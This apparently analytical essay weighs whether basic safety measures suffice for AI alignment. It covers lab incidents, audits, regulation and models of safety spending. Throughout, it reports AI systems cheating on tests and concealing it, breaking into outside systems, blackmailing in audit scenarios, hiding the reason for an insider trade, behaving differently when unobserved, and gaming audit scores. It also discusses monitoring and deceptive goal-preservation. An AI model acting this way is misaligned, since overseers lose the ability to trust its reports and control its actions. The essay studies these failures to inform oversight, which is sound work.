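Even the alignment failures came partly from careless training. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused changes to its training exercises for about a month in April and found problems in more than 10% of them. Its reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings, so flawed exercises stayed in use. But Anthropic had already put a lot of work into catching such flaws, and some flawed exercises still got past its checks.

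Carelessness therefore explains much of how the models reached other people's systems, and some of why they attacked them. The incidents are compatible with the easy case only if diligence means a standard that neither company met. Incidents that happen with all the new safeguards running will be better evidence. One discouraging sign is that OpenAI decided to pause training again in late September, a month after announcing its changes, and said it needed additional safeguards.

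### Why known measures lapse

The safeguards were strongest where customers would have noticed their absence. OpenAI protected its products with classifiers and automatic review, but did not use them in all its internal tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a similar gap at Anthropic, which introduced filters in May 2025 to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but did not apply them to its contractors' chats until about eleven months later. That lapse concerned misuse rather than misalignment, but customers would not have seen it either.

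Commercial pressure is therefore a poor safeguard for unreleased models, although these may be a company's most capable. Testers have a good reason to switch some protections off during a test, since they want to know what the model can do without them. But that makes isolation and monitoring more important, and the companies were weaker on both in these tests than they should have been.

Applying known measures can also take many staff and delay other work. In the spring Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Even then, the company overlooked tests by outside partners. It was also producing new training exercises faster than its systems could check them. OpenAI says its own repairs came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". A competitor that skips this work avoids such delays, at least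 until it has an incident of its own.

Some ways of spreading good practice take much less effort. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had disclosed a failure, and it found the January incident while assembling transcripts to share with METR. In both cases, outside information or scrutiny led the company to look where it had not looked before. A legal duty to report incidents could make this happen more often, but the rules need to cover models that never go on sale. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, European reporting rules may not cover the internal model that did most of the damage.

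### A promise that gave way to competition

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its safety measures to how capable its models are. That version included a pledge to pause development if the company's safety measures could not keep up. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that a new version, in effect from February, dropped the pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

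A reasonable argument for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones may take the lead, and the world may be no safer. But competition is also why a company in the steam-engine story skips safety work, and a pledge that lapses when a rival is close gives no protection in that situation. Even after the change, Anthropic paused some tests and training for several weeks in the summer, and it now supports slowing development if the whole industry does so under rules that others can verify.

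The new policy relies more on published goals and risk reports. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets out goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Publishing them makes failure more embarrassing, but the company still judges its own progress. In November, METR agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report that month on how well the company is meeting the policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

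### Audits by law and by agreement

Illinois has gone beyond relying on promises with a law on frontier AI, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The law requires annual independent audits of developers' safety practices (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). The threshold is $500 million in annual revenue, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*, so smaller developers are exempt.

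Congress may limit what states can do. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar new state duties on AI developers in three areas, including third-party auditing. That could stop other states from copying Illinois. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, proposed in November keeping state laws that are more protective than the federal one, but someone would still have to decide which laws qualify. A Utah legislator quoted in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) objected to a proposed three-year limit on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI."

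The White House chose a voluntary agreement, a one-page accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies agreed to monitor their models, keep an internal team to check that the controls work, bring in outside auditors, and have a committee of each company's board oversee the results. One aim is to stop models from gaining access to computer systems by hacking or by accident, as happened in the summer's tests.

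The accord had no deadlines at first, but according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed on 3 December to form the internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim to" have their board committees meet by then. None of this is legally binding, so a company that misses a deadline risks only its reputation and the administration's displeasure.

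An audit could have caught some of these failures without any new insight into alignment. If an auditor had asked OpenAI in June which of its tests ran without monitoring, and OpenAI had answered honestly, the auditor would have found the gap. The auditor would also have needed the authority to make the company act, because OpenAI's staff already knew about some of the warning signs.

A company that chooses, pays and can censor its auditor may get a lenient one. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors, and calls this a giant loophole in the accord. Her question is a good one, although she runs a firm that sells such assessments and so has an interest in stricter rules about who may do them.

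METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much an outside review depends on its terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it removed nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reviewers had much more access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying the details could speed up other developers. That worry is legitimate, and METR was free to say when a redaction affected its conclusions, but readers still have to take much of the assessment on trust. A public regulator with the right to see everything could check such evidence without publishing it.

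### What a funder would regret

If basic measures suffice but a company's failure to use them causes a catastrophe, we would regret doing too little work on adoption. The money spent on new alignment methods should have gone to adoption instead, but moving all safety funding to other problems would also have been a mistake.

The steam-engine author's 10% estimate of extinction risk is one pessimist's guess, but it gives a rough idea of the stakes. If it is right, work that removed a tenth of that risk would lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point. With about 8 billion people alive, that is equivalent to saving 80 million lives on average. If the risk is 1%, the same proportional reduction would be equivalent to saving 8 million.

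The figure also changes the argument about delay. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of deaths, a year's pause would do about as much harm as a 0.08-percentage-point rise in the chance of extinction. With a 10% risk from lapses, the pause would be worthwhile if companies used it to remove just 1% of that risk, or about 8% if AI would prevent nearly all deaths. They might well achieve that by spending the year on isolation, monitoring and audits, but not by merely waiting.

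OpenAI and Anthropic can afford their own monitoring, and both improved it within weeks of discovering their incidents, so a foundation's grants would probably do more good by funding auditors who don't depend on the companies' fees, people who can draft audit laws and defend them against repeal, and confidential channels through which employees can report problems. Grants could also help keep standards up once public attention has moved on.

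People already in the field can do some of this work. A researcher who has built a monitor for one model can check whether another company's monitor is running and what it misses. Other parts need lawyers, negotiators and people regulators trust. Karnofsky suspects that some people who insist that only brilliant new ideas can help are partly avoiding work they dislike, such as public relations. If alignment is easy, that work may be what prevents the catastrophe.

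## The loss if basic measures fail, and the limits of the asymmetry argument

Many people think that anyone who doesn't know whether alignment is easy or hard should prepare for the hard case, because wasted research money is a smaller loss than a catastrophe. This asymmetry argument has four premises:

1. Nobody can yet tell whether basic measures will suffice.
2. If they suffice, unneeded alignment research costs a limited amount.
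3. If they don't, a world that has done too little research could lose everything, permanently.
4. More research would make that loss less likely.

The conclusion is that funders should put more into alignment than the probability of the hard case would suggest by itself.

Unneeded safety research costs at most about $900 million a year, which could otherwise save up to 180,000 lives. An AI catastrophe could kill 8 billion people, about 44,000 times as many. A year of research is therefore worth its cost if it lowers the chance of extinction by about 0.002 percentage points.

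That standard is easy to meet, but it applies only to research, because a long halt to AI development would cause a far greater loss if it proved unnecessary.

### Which methods to trust

Worley (2019), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, applies this reasoning to the choice of safety methods. He distinguishes false negatives, where people reject a method that would have worked, from false positives, where they trust a method that then fails. A false negative delays the benefits of safe AGI, a comparatively small loss, while a false positive could release an unsafe AGI, a loss he calls "astronomically large". He concludes that, all else equal, researchers should prefer false negatives.

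Worley uses the rule to choose assumptions that nobody can check, such as whether there are moral facts. Suppose an AI system takes the Golden Rule to be a moral fact. Alice wants to be the only person who eats cake, and Bob wants to be the only person who eats pie. The system reasons that Alice wants others not to have cake, so she must not want any herself, and it reasons the same way about Bob and pie. Both lose something they could easily have had. A system that keeps an open mind about moral facts can give Alice the cake and Bob the pie, and can still change course if it finds good evidence for the Golden Rule. Worley recommends the open-minded assumption because it does the least damage if it is wrong.

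Worley's rule depends on the claim that AGI will bring either enormous benefits or catastrophe, with little in between. If many failures are survivable, trusting a bad method is often a mistake people can correct. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, the company investigated and tightened its controls. Worley would presumably answer that a superintelligent system would not give anyone the chance to correct the mistake.

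He also assumes that somebody will eventually build AGI. If a careful company rejects a method that would have worked, a less careful one may go ahead with something worse. The phrase "all else equal" excludes this possibility, which companies in a race can't ignore.

The rule doesn't clearly support more research. Worley notes that researchers who try more long shots will miss fewer good methods but get more false positives. A funder who took the rule literally would therefore pay for fewer speculative projects. The solution is to treat trying a method and relying on it as separate decisions. Funding a long shot is fairly safe as long as the method must pass difficult tests before anyone relies on it to release a dangerous system.

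### How much risk to accept for growth

The economist Charles Jones has tried to put numbers on the asymmetry. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. He supposed that AI raises growth to 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and he says openly that he made up the risk figure. In his model, people should keep using the AI until

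value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk

For the average American today, the left side is about 6 and the right side is 10, so people carry on. As they get richer, extra goods matter less to them and extra years of life matter more, so the left side rises until it reaches 10. How quickly this happens depends on their risk aversion, which in the model measures how fast extra consumption loses its value.

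| Risk aversion | Best time to keep using AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right side is only 5, and people should stop immediately at all three levels of risk aversion.

The model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) gives a much stricter limit. If AI would raise growth to 30% a year and risk aversion is 1.5, the model implies that people should develop it only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. The limits range from 0.28% to 33%, so none of them should be used as a safety standard. But except at the lowest level of risk aversion, even very fast growth justifies only a small risk of extinction, because people who are already well off gain relatively little from more wealth.

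Longer lives change this. Jones reports in slides from August 2025 that if AI halved death rates, even people with a risk aversion of 3 would accept a 25% risk. A person who would otherwise die of cancer cares about their total chance of dying, whether from cancer or from AI. Bostrom's case for launching early relies on the same point.

### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much is worth spending to make it safer. He starts from the response to Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a disease that threatened to kill roughly 0.3% of them. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large.

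In the model, spending removes part of the risk, and each additional dollar removes less than the one before. These are the main assumptions:

| Assumption | Baseline | Range in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction without any spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that spending could ever remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Part of that share removed by a year's GDP | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
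| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5–20 |
| Weight given to future generations | None | None |

With the baseline values, Jones finds that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations, the best amount averages 8.1% of GDP. It is at least 1% in about 65% of them and zero in 33%. Spending nothing is best when the risk is already very low or when money can do little to reduce it.

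These percentages look too high. At $10 million a life, eliminating a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per American and remove only a third of that risk, a benefit worth about $33,000. The equations in the March 2025 draft seem to include ten years of spending in the fall in risk but only one year in the cost. If all ten years count as a cost, the best level of spending in the baseline is zero.

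Large spending is still justified if the risk is higher. Jones concluded that a risk of 0.5% would justify spending 8.3% of GDP, but with the full cost included, it takes a risk of 5% to justify that much. He cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Someone who accepts those estimates should still want far more spending than the roughly $1.85 billion in safety grants expected in 2026. Someone who puts the risk at 1% needs a further reason, such as concern for future generations or people in other countries, or a cheaper way to reduce the risk. The first few billion dollars may well achieve more per dollar than Jones assumes, since his estimate of effectiveness is a guess.

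The risk he considers also includes criminals who use AI to design a virus, so part of the money would be useful even in the easy case.

Lashkari (2025), in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, questions whether a government can choose safety spending separately from the speed of AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk affect both. He also asks whether planners who distrust their probabilities should choose the action that does best under the least favourable ones. Following this rule would not necessarily lead them to spend more. If the possibilities they consider include one where the risk is high and safety spending achieves nothing, that is the least favourable, and planners following the rule would spend nothing.

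### Working for the sake of a 1% chance

The asymmetry argument can keep people in alignment research even after they decide that the problem is probably easy. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety*, a LessWrong post, describes a safety researcher who was fairly sure that alignment would happen by default. When he said so, people asked whether he was really more than 99% sure, and whether he shouldn't keep going because of the remaining 1%.

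The post accepts that "1% of huge is huge", but adds that people should notice when their top priority has arguably become 100 times less important, and that others should let them step back.

Both points are right, and which one should decide the researcher's career depends on how much the research lowers the risk. If the hard case has a probability of 1%, a year of advanced research has to lower the risk in that case by about 0.2 percentage points to save as many lives as the best health charities would. Lowering it from 50% to 49% would save far more lives than the charities. Lowering it by only a tenth of a point would save less than half as many.

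Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, offers a similar comparison for a company that takes computing power from its customers and gives it to safety research. In the model, customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received while AI advances from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything. The effect on the probability of catastrophe depends on how large that probability was to begin with:

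| Without extra safety research | With it | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 51% | 24 |
| 25% | 14% | 11 |
| 10% | 5.3% | 4.7 |
| 5% | 2.6% | 2.4 |

These numbers come from a scenario based on forecasters' judgements, not measurements. Customers give up the same amount in every row but get about a tenth as much protection in the last row as in the first. If the pattern continued down to a 1% risk, they would get about half a percentage point of protection. Many people would still accept that trade, but it would no longer be obvious that it should come before everything else.

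A commenter on the LessWrong post replied that alignment by default is a minority opinion and that nobody knows how hard the problem is. The post's author agreed that nobody should be more than 99% sure after taking other people's views into account. Suppose the researcher puts the probability of the hard case at 1%, but thinks there is a 20% chance that the pessimists, who put it at 60%, have judged the evidence better. He should then act on a probability of about 13%. That probability gives him a better reason to stay than a 1% chance of saving the world, though it also means his original confidence was too high.

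Even if a 1% chance of the hard case is enough to justify the research, a one-in-a-million chance is not enough for someone who counts only people alive today. For that person, even research that was certain to prevent the catastrophe would not be worth its cost if the probability of the hard case were below about one in 44,000. Someone who also counts a million times as many future people has practically no lower limit, and would have to give up almost any present good for a tiny chance of saving them. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism.

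Fanaticism is less of a problem when the alternatives also affect the distant future. An engineered pandemic or a permanent dictatorship could ruin that future too, so counting future people also makes preventing those disasters more valuable. The choice between alignment and pandemic defence then depends on how likely each danger is and how much the work reduces it. But concern for the future can still put alignment far ahead of malaria nets, and people who find that unacceptable have to limit the weight they give to future lives or to very small probabilities.

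### Where extra research changes the outcome

A large loss justifies more research only if research can change the outcome. An extra hour of revision matters most to a student on the border between passing and failing, and hardly at all to one who would pass or fail regardless. The leverage of effort is how much one more unit of it changes the outcome.

A common way to model this is an S-shaped logistic curve:

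chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here z measures how far the world is from the midpoint, where success and failure are equally likely. A small extra effort has an effect of p × (1 − p), where p is the current chance of success. This is 0.25 at the midpoint and about 0.045 three units away in either direction.

Suppose, for illustration, that a funder believes alignment has a 0.5 probability of being easy, 0.2 of being moderately hard and 0.3 of being very hard. The funder can work out how much each case contributes to the expected value of research by multiplying its probability by the effect extra effort would have in that case.

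| Case | Probability | Position (z) | Chance of success | Effect of extra effort | Share of research's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.5 | +3 | 95% | 0.045 | 26% |
| Middling | 0.2 | 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 58% |
| Very hard | 0.3 | −3 | 5% | 0.045 | 16% |

The case where alignment is moderately difficult accounts for 58% of the value, even though it is the least likely of the three. Situations like this, in which people's choices make the most difference, are sometimes called affectable worlds. A funder who thinks this way should favour research that would help in this case over research that only matters if alignment is trivial or almost impossible.

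The table probably overstates the easy case's share of the value of extra research, because a 5% chance of failure is high for a problem that basic measures are supposed to solve. At six units above the midpoint, the chance of failure is about 0.25%, and the easy case accounts for only 2% of that value.

Leverage weakens the asymmetry argument but doesn't defeat it. The middling and very hard cases together account for half of the probability and about three quarters of the value of extra research, which is still a reason to lean towards alignment. But the money should go to problems that researchers have a fair chance of solving, and imagining the worst possible scenario is a poor way to identify them.

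Using these shares for other decisions would be a mistake. Under the funder's beliefs, the overall chance of failure is about 41%, most of it from the very hard case. A company deciding whether to release a system should use that 41%. If it ignores the very hard case because research can do little to change the outcome there, it will badly underestimate the danger.

The shares also apply only to small amounts of extra effort. A programme large enough to move the world three units along the curve would raise the chance of success from 5% to 50% in the very hard case and from 50% to 95% in the middling case. The gains are equal, but the funder thinks the very hard case is more likely, so that case would account for about 55% of the programme's value and the middling case for 36%. A foundation that adds a few million dollars should therefore concentrate on the middling case, while governments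 planning a programme on the scale of Apollo might reasonably aim at the very hard one. Nobody knows whether even a programme of that size would move the world three units.

### When research cannot catch up

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows how safety research can fall short even if a company devotes all its resources to it. In its scenario, a regulator limits the monthly risk of catastrophe and the development time. Without new safety knowledge, the final AI system would be about 57 times too dangerous, so researchers have to halve the danger almost six times. This takes about 17 months if all of the company's computing power goes to safety. The regulator allows 30 months for the whole project, including 12 months of delay.

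If safety research is only half as productive as the scenario assumes, the halvings take about 34 months. No division of the computing power can then satisfy both limits, so the regulator has to accept either more risk or a longer delay. Gan stresses that the regulator must write the rules before anyone knows how productive the research is.

In the very hard case, the best choice would have been to stop AI development, and a few more alignment grants would have changed little. People would mainly regret not spending more on negotiating a halt, on ways to check that other countries were keeping to it, and on evidence clear enough to persuade governments that they needed one. The asymmetry argument also supports that work, but anyone who campaigns for a halt needs better evidence than a foundation needs to fund another laboratory.

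### Permanent losses in the easy case

Even if basic measures are enough to align AI, a small group could seize power with the help of obedient AI, or a terrorist could use it to engineer a pandemic. Overspending on alignment would then lead to a permanent loss if it displaced work that would have prevented such a disaster. The asymmetry argument leaves out this possibility because it treats wasted money as the worst possible mistake when alignment is easy.

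In the invented foundation's original table, putting most of the money into alignment was worth 80 in the easy case. Suppose the true value is 52, because neglecting other problems leaves the world much more exposed to a coup.

| Option | Value, easy case | Value, hard case | Largest regret | Expected value at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: mostly advanced alignment research | 52 | 50 | 40 | 51 |
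| B: balanced | 88 | 42 | 8 | 65 |
| C: mostly other problems | 92 | 20 | 30 | 56 |

Before this change, A and B tied for the highest expected value at even odds, with 65 each. Now A has the lowest at even odds, and it has the highest only if the probability of the easy case is below about 0.18, down from 0.5. B is still the minimax regret choice.

Defenders of the asymmetry argument can fairly say that 52 is too low. At even odds, A falls behind C only if neglecting other problems in the easy case does more harm than neglecting alignment in the hard case. That is a strong claim, because the hard case could end in extinction, while most people would survive even a dictatorship.

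The value should also fall only if the foundation's money would have made a difference. If a coup would have happened whatever the foundation funded, all three options lose the same amount in the easy case, and the regrets stay the same. The loss is smaller if aligned AI could repair part of it later.

The assumption that the easy case is safe therefore needs its own defence. Lashkari makes a related criticism of Jones, whose models count only deaths. He asks about catastrophes that leave people alive, such as mass unemployment or the concentration of economic and political power. Someone who thinks such losses could be permanent should compare them directly with misalignment rather than assume that the hard case always has more at stake.

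### Research that hides the problem

More alignment research might even make the hard case worse. Suppose a company catches its model lying in 10 out of 1,000 tests and trains the model until it passes them all. If alignment is easy, the model has become more honest, but if alignment is hard, it may have learned to recognise the tests. The company would then be more inclined to release the model widely because of its perfect record.

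In *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, Sammy Martin argues that a technique too weak to align a transformative system can at most make the system look aligned for a while. Many such techniques also make the system more useful and easier to sell. At best they take researchers away from better methods, and at worst they speed up AI development while concealing the danger. We can't tell which techniques are too weak because nobody knows how hard alignment is. Martin thinks this explains a common complaint among researchers, that "everyone more optimistic about alignment than me is just working on capabilities".

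This undermines the premise that more research makes a catastrophe less likely, since the effect depends on the kind of research. But it is a poor reason to stop improving ordinary techniques. Martin points out that more advanced methods build on simpler ones. For example, people may supervise a powerful system with the help of AI assistants, which they will probably train using human feedback. Chris Olah responded to the uncertainty by supporting any method that would reduce the risk in some scenario and that nobody would otherwise work on. This favours advanced methods over refining the ones that companies already use, but Martin wonders whether it is the right response, because a neglected method can also hide problems.

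Gan's model of computing power suggests which uncertainties matter most. A regulator must choose a fixed division of computing power before learning which of 13 kinds of safety research is the real one, and picks the division with the smallest maximum regret. In ten of the 13, safety research does not make AI more capable. Under the 11.5% limit on lost customer services, the regret in these ten is at most 0.15 percentage points of catastrophe risk, even though some are much more productive than others. In the remaining three, safety research also advances capability, and the regret can reach 5.9 points.

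The larger regret arises because research that also improves the product costs customers less, so the regulator could have required more of it. This seems to favour research with commercial benefits, but the model assumes that safety research always lowers the risk, and Martin's worry is about research that only seems to. The model also assumes the same underlying danger for all 13 kinds of research, so the finding of small regret in the other ten cases is useful to a regulator who already believes that danger is serious, but of little use to one who thinks alignment might be easy.

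A funder can reduce the risk of false reassurance by paying people to look for failures as well as fix them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that a claim of safety should have to survive severe tests, and that a score of 99.9% is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed. In the lying example, the company should give its model tests that it did not use in training, preferably ones that outsiders designed and the model is unlikely to recognise as tests. If the lies come back, the company has learned that its training hid the problem. If they don't, it has better evidence of honesty than the original perfect score, though a sufficiently capable model might still tell that it was being tested.

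## Evidence up to late 2026 on whether basic measures suffice

To see how far a good test result should change anyone's mind about alignment, we can ask how likely it was in the easy case and how likely in the hard case:

odds of the easy case afterwards = odds beforehand × (probability of the result in the easy case ÷ probability of the result in the hard case)

Suppose a funder gives the easy case a probability of 50%, and a new model then passes an audit. If the model had a 90% chance of passing in the easy case and a 60% chance in the hard case, the likelihood ratio is 1.5 and the funder's probability should rise to 60%. If it was equally likely to pass in both cases, the probability should stay at 50%, however good the score.

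### The audits of Claude in 2025

At the start of 2025, companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. Some researchers expected this to produce deceptive models with goals of their own, and the early signs were bad. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike recalls that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on programming tests and that early versions of Claude Opus 4 had record rates of deception. He wrote his colleagues a worried memo that he now says "didn't age well".

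He changed his mind mainly because of automated audits. An AI auditor receives a scenario to investigate, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web or a model that faces shutdown unless it harms people. The auditor tries to make the model under test misbehave, and another AI system grades the result. Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better than the two models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, did better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.5.

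Anthropic used basic measures against agentic misalignment, in which a model working on its own harms the people it works for, for example by blackmailing someone who plans to replace it. It added some example data, new training prompts and artificial data for the system that assigns rewards. Leike says the rate has been "essentially 0" since Sonnet 4.5.

The models might have scored well because they recognised the audits. Anthropic found and removed training data that was making Opus 4.5 much more aware of being tested. If the good scores had depended on that awareness, removing the data should have made them worse. Instead, the finished model was less aware of tests and better behaved. This is the most persuasive part of Leike's evidence, although other changes to the training may explain some of the improvement. Leike also says he cannot speak for other companies' models.

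We would expect results like these in the easy case. They would be surprising in the hard case Leike had feared, where reinforcement learning soon makes models deceptive and resistant to correction. But the 2025 audits would have looked much the same if the trouble only starts once people can no longer follow what a model is doing.

### How models behave when people ask them

Garriga-Alonso bases his optimism on experiments by other researchers. In one, Apollo Research had a ChatGPT-based agent trade shares. Colleagues told the agent they were counting on it, and it received a tip about a secret merger. It traded on the tip and hid the reason. Garriga-Alonso thinks it had correctly guessed what its managers wanted, because it almost never made such trades when its instructions strongly discouraged them and almost always did when its instructions strongly encouraged them. He concludes that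 the agent was trying to please people and had no aim of its own.

He was also struck by how easily Cundy and Gleave reduced lying with a lie detector that reads a model's internal activity. They never updated the detector during training, so the model could have learned to fool it, but the detector kept working.

His best argument is that nobody has seen a model plan a takeover in the reasoning it writes out before acting, which people can read. Models may be too weak to take over, but they are also too weak to hide such a plan, so somebody would probably have noticed one. The trading experiment is weaker evidence, because a misaligned model could also follow clear instructions when that suited it.

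Tests from 2026 contradict his claim that a model which has cheated will admit it when asked. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on hacking tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it. Anthropic later questioned Claude Mythos 5 about the test in which it had published malicious software. The model was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers, whereas an honest model would have given the same answer in both cases.

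Cheating does respond to training, however. The safety company Gray Swan gives AI agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and counts how often they cheat, keeping the tasks private so that developers cannot train on them. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* lists rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that a newer Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8% of runs. We would expect such large differences between developers if the methods work and some companies apply them better than others. They would be a little less likely in the hard case, where a low rate could also mean that a model had become good at noticing tests.

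### Dalrymple's change of mind

Transformer reports that David Dalrymple, who cut his estimate of extinction risk from 40–50% to 5–8%, is optimistic about using trusted, weaker models to monitor stronger ones, particularly because current models are more aligned than he expected.

A fall of that size is a roughly twelvefold change in the odds. To justify it alone, the new evidence would have to be about twelve times as likely in a world that survives as in one that doesn't. Neither the audits nor the experiments that Garriga-Alonso cites seems nearly that strong, though Dalrymple may also have changed his mind about older arguments. He was probably reacting to much the same evidence as Leike and Garriga-Alonso, so a funder who has already accounted for that evidence shouldn't count his conclusion as a further reason for optimism.

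*My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026) moves the other way, from an estimate of 3.38% a year earlier to 17.42%, a sixfold increase in the odds of catastrophe.

### Automated researchers and ten known failures

Leike's plan for harder problems depends on AI systems that can do alignment research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how well such systems can already correct ten known faults, including deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

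For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature and proposed training methods. They tried each method on a small model for about 30 minutes, looked at the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The researchers measured progress as

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

so a model that improved from 40 to 70 out of 100 would have closed half the gap. They combined the scores from three to five sets of tests in a way that gave an agent no credit unless the model improved on all of them. They also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

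Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. On deception they averaged 85%, while methods proposed by six experienced human researchers averaged 20%. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure comes from the best of many attempts.

The improvements carried over to tests the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large, but not when the agents had only one set of tests to work with. Training against a narrow test can therefore raise the score without changing behaviour much elsewhere.

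In a more realistic trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of a more capable model, Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it found roughly 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 was working to raise the same audit score that the researchers reported, and Chen and colleagues caution that the result covers only those ten faults.

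The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. The researchers detected this partly by reading the agents' reasoning.

This study would probably have gone well in the easy case, and almost as well in the hard case, because somebody had already defined each fault and built a way to measure it. The hard case is about faults that people cannot measure reliably. The researchers also did not check whether the improvements survive a lot of further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

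The study is more relevant to what funders should pay for. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, while the study's human researchers earned $150 an hour. A foundation that pays people to search for fixes to well-defined faults may therefore regret it whether alignment is easy or hard. People are still needed to find new faults and work out how to measure them.

### Hubinger's reasons for doubt

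Evan Hubinger agrees that current models are mostly well aligned. But in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he argues that developers have not yet faced the difficulties that would make alignment hard. In early 2024, he described three ways training might produce a catastrophically misaligned model and estimated the probability of each.

The least likely possibility was that a model trained only to predict text would develop its own goals as it grew. He gave this a 5–10% chance, and has since lowered it to 1–5% because much larger models have stayed harmless in this respect.

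Hubinger gave 10–15% to the danger that reinforcement learning brings out a bad character from among the many a model can imitate. Developers have seen this happen, but so far the bad characters have been easy to catch. They write down their plans, and their misdeeds, such as blackmail, resemble those of AI villains in fiction. He expects more capable models to imitate more capable characters, some of which will hide their intentions much better.

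The third danger, to which he gave 20–25%, comes from training models on long tasks in the real world. Suppose a company trains a model to run a business for a year. The model earns more reward if it gathers money and influence and keeps itself running, so enough of this training might produce an agent with lasting goals of its own. That agent would have a reason to behave well during training to keep its goals from being changed. Rewarding good results could not correct those goals, since the agent would already be producing good results.

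In late 2025, Hubinger thought developers had done little training on long tasks. The evidence from 2026 is mildly reassuring. The models in Anthropic's four hacking incidents worked for between 10 and 34 hours, but Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task or of attempts to escape oversight. It also searched about 481 million records and found no other incident as serious. However, in the hard case Hubinger describes, we would also see this until companies do much more training on long tasks.

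His view is therefore difficult to test in advance, but not impossible, as he showed by lowering one of his estimates. If companies trained models on year-long tasks, and inspection of the models' internal workings found no hidden goals, he should lower his third estimate too.

### What might break with superhuman models

Leike shares much of this concern, so he describes current work as "on easy mode". He says that once people can no longer follow a model's output, developers will be trying to raise a score on a test they "can't look at and don't fully trust". Anthropic spent much of 2025 working on supervising hard tasks that have no clear right answer, but he reports little progress.

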